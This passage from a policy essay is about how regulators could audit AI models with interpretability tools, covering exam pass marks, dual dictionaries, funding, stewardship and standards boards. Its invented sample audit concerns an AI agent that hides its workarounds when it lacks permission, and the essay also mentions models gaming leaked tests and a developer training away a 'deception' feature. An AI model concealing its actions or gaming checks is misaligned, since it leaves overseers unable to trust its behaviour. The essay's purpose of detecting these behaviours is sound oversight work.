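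The pass mark is harder to set. To be 95% confident that a method finds at least 95% of planted behaviours, an examiner would need to see it find 59 out of 59. This is because a method that finds 95% of them would find $n$ in a row with probability $0.95^n$, which first drops below 5% at $n = 59$. No tool in AuditBench came close to this standard, so a regulator might do better to publish the scores than to declare that anyone has passed.

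The exam could also create new lock-in, since auditors would concentrate on the behaviours it covers. Samuel Marks of Anthropic was first author of the 2025 game and a co-author of AuditBench, the study of natural behaviours, the sandbagging game and the saboteur exercise. His experience is valuable, but an examiner that took all its tests from this work would rely heavily on one lab's idea of what to look for.

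### Ask for a second dictionary

A regulator could accept only findings that hold under two dictionaries trained with different seeds and on different text, ideally by different suppliers. Features in the two dictionaries may not match one to one, so the auditor would compare which transcripts each dictionary flags and how weakening the relevant features changes the model's behavior.

Suppose each dictionary misses 5% of dangerous transcripts and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent:

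| Rule | Dangerous transcripts missed | Harmless transcripts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Use one dictionary | 5% | 2% |
| Both must flag | 9.75% | 0.04% |
| Either may flag | 0.25% | 3.96% |

Requiring both dictionaries to agree makes an accusation more reliable but nearly doubles the number of misses. A regulator should therefore require agreement before acting against a company, but treat a flag from either dictionary as a reason to read the transcript. It shouldn't let a company dismiss a worrying result because only one dictionary flagged it.

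The second dictionary already exists for some open models, but the developer of a closed model would have to let someone else collect the activations. Using neurons as the second check takes less work because they don't need a trained dictionary. None of this helps with behaviour that doesn't show up in either set of units.

### A sample audit report

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a company's AI agent hides its workarounds when it lacks permission to do something. The report could use a common format, the auditor's exam results and two dictionaries. The details below are invented.

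| Part of the report | What the auditor states | What the regulator could check |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The version's name and a hash of its weights | Whether customers use the same version |
| Place | The residual stream after layer 40, under its standard name | Whether other software reads the same numbers there |
| Material | 2,000 transcripts, how the auditor chose them, and a hash of the file | Whether the auditor left out any awkward cases |
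| Exam | The team found 41 of 60 planted behaviours and wrongly accused 3 of 40 clean models; conversation alone found 30 | The examiner's records |
| Dictionary A | One feature flagged 31 transcripts | The same result from a fresh run |
| Dictionary B | Two features flagged 27 transcripts, including 22 of those flagged by A | A fresh run, and whether the two suppliers worked separately |
| Human reading | 14 of the 36 flagged transcripts contain a hidden workaround | The 36 transcripts and a random sample of the others |
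| Effect | The model hid workarounds in 40% of repeated runs, 12% with A's feature weakened, 15% with B's weakened and 39% with random features weakened | The same experiment on a few transcripts |

The regulator could check all of this without deciding whether A's feature means "concealment". The transcripts show what the model did, and the last row shows that both sets of features affect that behavior. Even without access to the activations, the regulator could check the exam records and read the transcripts.

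The two dictionaries also help to estimate how many cases the auditor missed. Suppose A caught 12 of the 14 real cases, B caught 11, and 9 were the same. Ecologists use overlaps like this to estimate how many fish are in a lake:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{12 \times 11}{9} \approx 14.7$$

The estimate of 14.7 real cases suggests that the auditor, who found 14, missed about one. But the formula assumes that the dictionaries make independent errors. If both tend to miss the same subtle cases, the true number is higher, so the report should call 14.7 a low estimate. If the auditor had counted only transcripts that both dictionaries flagged, the report would have left out 5 of the 14 real cases.

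The exam result limits what the auditor can say about behaviours that weren't planted. For example, a team that missed 19 of 60 planted behaviours can't assure a regulator that the model has no other hidden ones.

### Pay for public dictionaries

Public funding would give small auditors a dictionary that didn't come from the company they were auditing. A public project could avoid most of the cost of storing activations by recomputing them when it needs them. At $20 per terabyte a month, storing the 110 petabytes in Google's figures for Gemma Scope 2 would cost $2.2 million a month.

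The number of operations needed to train a set of dictionaries is roughly

$$C = 6PT + 2NT$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters in the dictionaries, $N$ the number in the model, and $T$ the number of training tokens. Alibaba's figures for Qwen3.5-27B give about 54 billion for $P$ and 27 billion for $N$. With 10 billion tokens, $C$ is about $3.8 \times 10^{21}$, and running the model accounts for only a seventh of that. A GPU that does $10^{14}$ useful operations a second would need about 10,500 hours, or $31,500 at $3 an hour. Covering three hook points per layer, with three seeds for each, would bring the total to about $284,000.

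The labels would need more human work. One dictionary for each of the 64 layers gives about 5.2 million features. An AI model could label them for around $16,000, if each took 3,000 tokens at $1 per million. Checking a 1% sample by hand, at five minutes per label, would take almost 4,400 hours and cost about $260,000 at $60 an hour.

For three models of this size, the computing and labels would therefore cost about $1.7 million. Five staff at $300,000 each would bring the total to $3.2 million. These are rough assumptions, and failed runs could easily double the computing cost, but a national research funder could afford the project.

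The US-funded NDIF, which already runs open models for researchers, could do this work, as could a group of universities. Funders should pay at least two teams to work separately, because a single public dictionary could become as entrenched as a private one, and officials might also be reluctant to criticise their own product. No team could study closed models unless a developer or a regulator gave it access.

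### Move the tool to a neutral steward

A company can give its tool to a non-profit while its employees keep the final say, as with the Model Context Protocol. Anthropic gave up more control over Petri, whose development Meridian Labs now directs.

A regulator could judge the steward's independence by asking what would happen in a dispute with the originator. The steward should be able to make a change that most users want even if the originator opposes it, and to keep the tool running and publish the next version if the originator withdraws its staff and money. This requires maintainers with other employers, several sources of funding, and a plan for future work that the originator can't block. For a small tool, two or three maintainers might cost less than $1 million a year.

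Handing a tool to an independent steward would not undo the originator's earlier choices, such as Petri's scoring categories. If the tool is a dictionary for a closed model, the handover should also include a contract that guarantees access to each new model's activations, because without it the steward will soon be maintaining a dictionary for a model that nobody uses.

### Give each version an expiry date

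Version numbers let readers see which definition an auditor used, and an expiry date makes someone reconsider the definition. Faveri and colleagues contrast INSPIRE with NanoDefine, a project to work out which materials count as nanomaterials under EU rules. NanoDefine built its software so researchers could add new methods and definitions, and the software remained usable when the European Commission revised the official definition.

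A translation table would preserve comparisons between versions. Suppose last year's model had 8 flagged transcripts per 1,000 under the old version of a standard. This year's model has 12 under the old version and 20 under the new one. On the new scale, last year's figure would be about

$$8 \times \frac{20}{12} \approx 13.3$$

The model's rate has therefore risen by 50%, but an official who compared only the published figures, 8 and 20, would think it had risen by 150%. The calculation is valid if the new version raises every model's count by the same proportion, which auditors could test by running both versions on several models. Running both would roughly double the work in the changeover year, and someone would have to keep the old transcripts or models.

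Expiry dates can also backfire. Europe's standards bodies have already missed a deadline for AI standards. If an old version expired before its replacement was ready, companies would again have to write their own definitions. A regulator could let companies keep using an expired version but require them to justify it, instead of presuming that it was good enough. Even then, a busy committee might simply renew the old text.

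### A board to keep the standard current

Someone has to decide when a standard needs to change. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, argue for a permanent, independent board instead of a committee that writes one standard. They point to the US accounting standards board, which issues guidance as new questions arise.

They think fixed standards can do harm. When a rule sets a maximum score, companies have a reason to get as close to it as they can. Public tests can leak into training data, so models learn to pass them. ChatGPT changed so much in little more than a year that, in their view, an audit standard written for its first version would already have been inadequate.

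Their board would rely mainly on broad principles, such as openness about training, and add specific rules where necessary. It would also want auditors to report a failure even if the company fixed it before release. In interpretability, this would help protect against a developer that trained a model until a "deception" feature stopped firing and then published only the clean result.

Manheim and colleagues concede that a board wouldn't by itself prevent regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the body meant to oversee it. The danger is especially great in interpretability because so many of the experts work for AI companies or depend on their models. Flexible guidance also makes results harder to compare from year to year, so the board would still need to number each version and keep old and new versions in use together for a time. It would probably do more good by running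 exams and comparing rival tools than by choosing an official dictionary.

### A public list of developers' choices

Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (2026) proposes a taxonomy of decisions, not of the insides of models. The EU's AI Office would maintain a public list of the points in a model's development where a company has to make a value judgement. Each company would record what it decided at each point and why, but the list wouldn't dictate the decision.

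One example is from OpenAI's tests of what GPT-6 Astra could do if someone tried to misuse it. When the model refused a task, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This is a cautious choice because it risks overestimating the danger. Martino Lena accepts that it is defensible, but objects that OpenAI presents it in the system card like any technical detail. Another example is OpenAI's decision to release the model although its reasoning had become harder to monitor. The third is Anthropic's decision not to give AISI pre-release access to Mythos 5.1, days before it promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

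The same list could cover interpretability. A company would have to explain why it flagged transcripts at the 99th percentile, or why it treated a feature for fictional lies as harmless. If three companies gave different reasons, the AI Office could question them without adopting any company's vocabulary. The running cost would be modest, mostly for staff to maintain the list and read the answers.

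But disclosing a bad choice doesn't make it better. Companies could copy wording the AI Office had accepted before, and the list could itself become a fixed set of headings, leading people to overlook whatever isn't on it. The Office would also have to recognise which choices involve values, including those that look purely technical. For example, the number of features in a dictionary can determine whether "deception" has a feature of its own.
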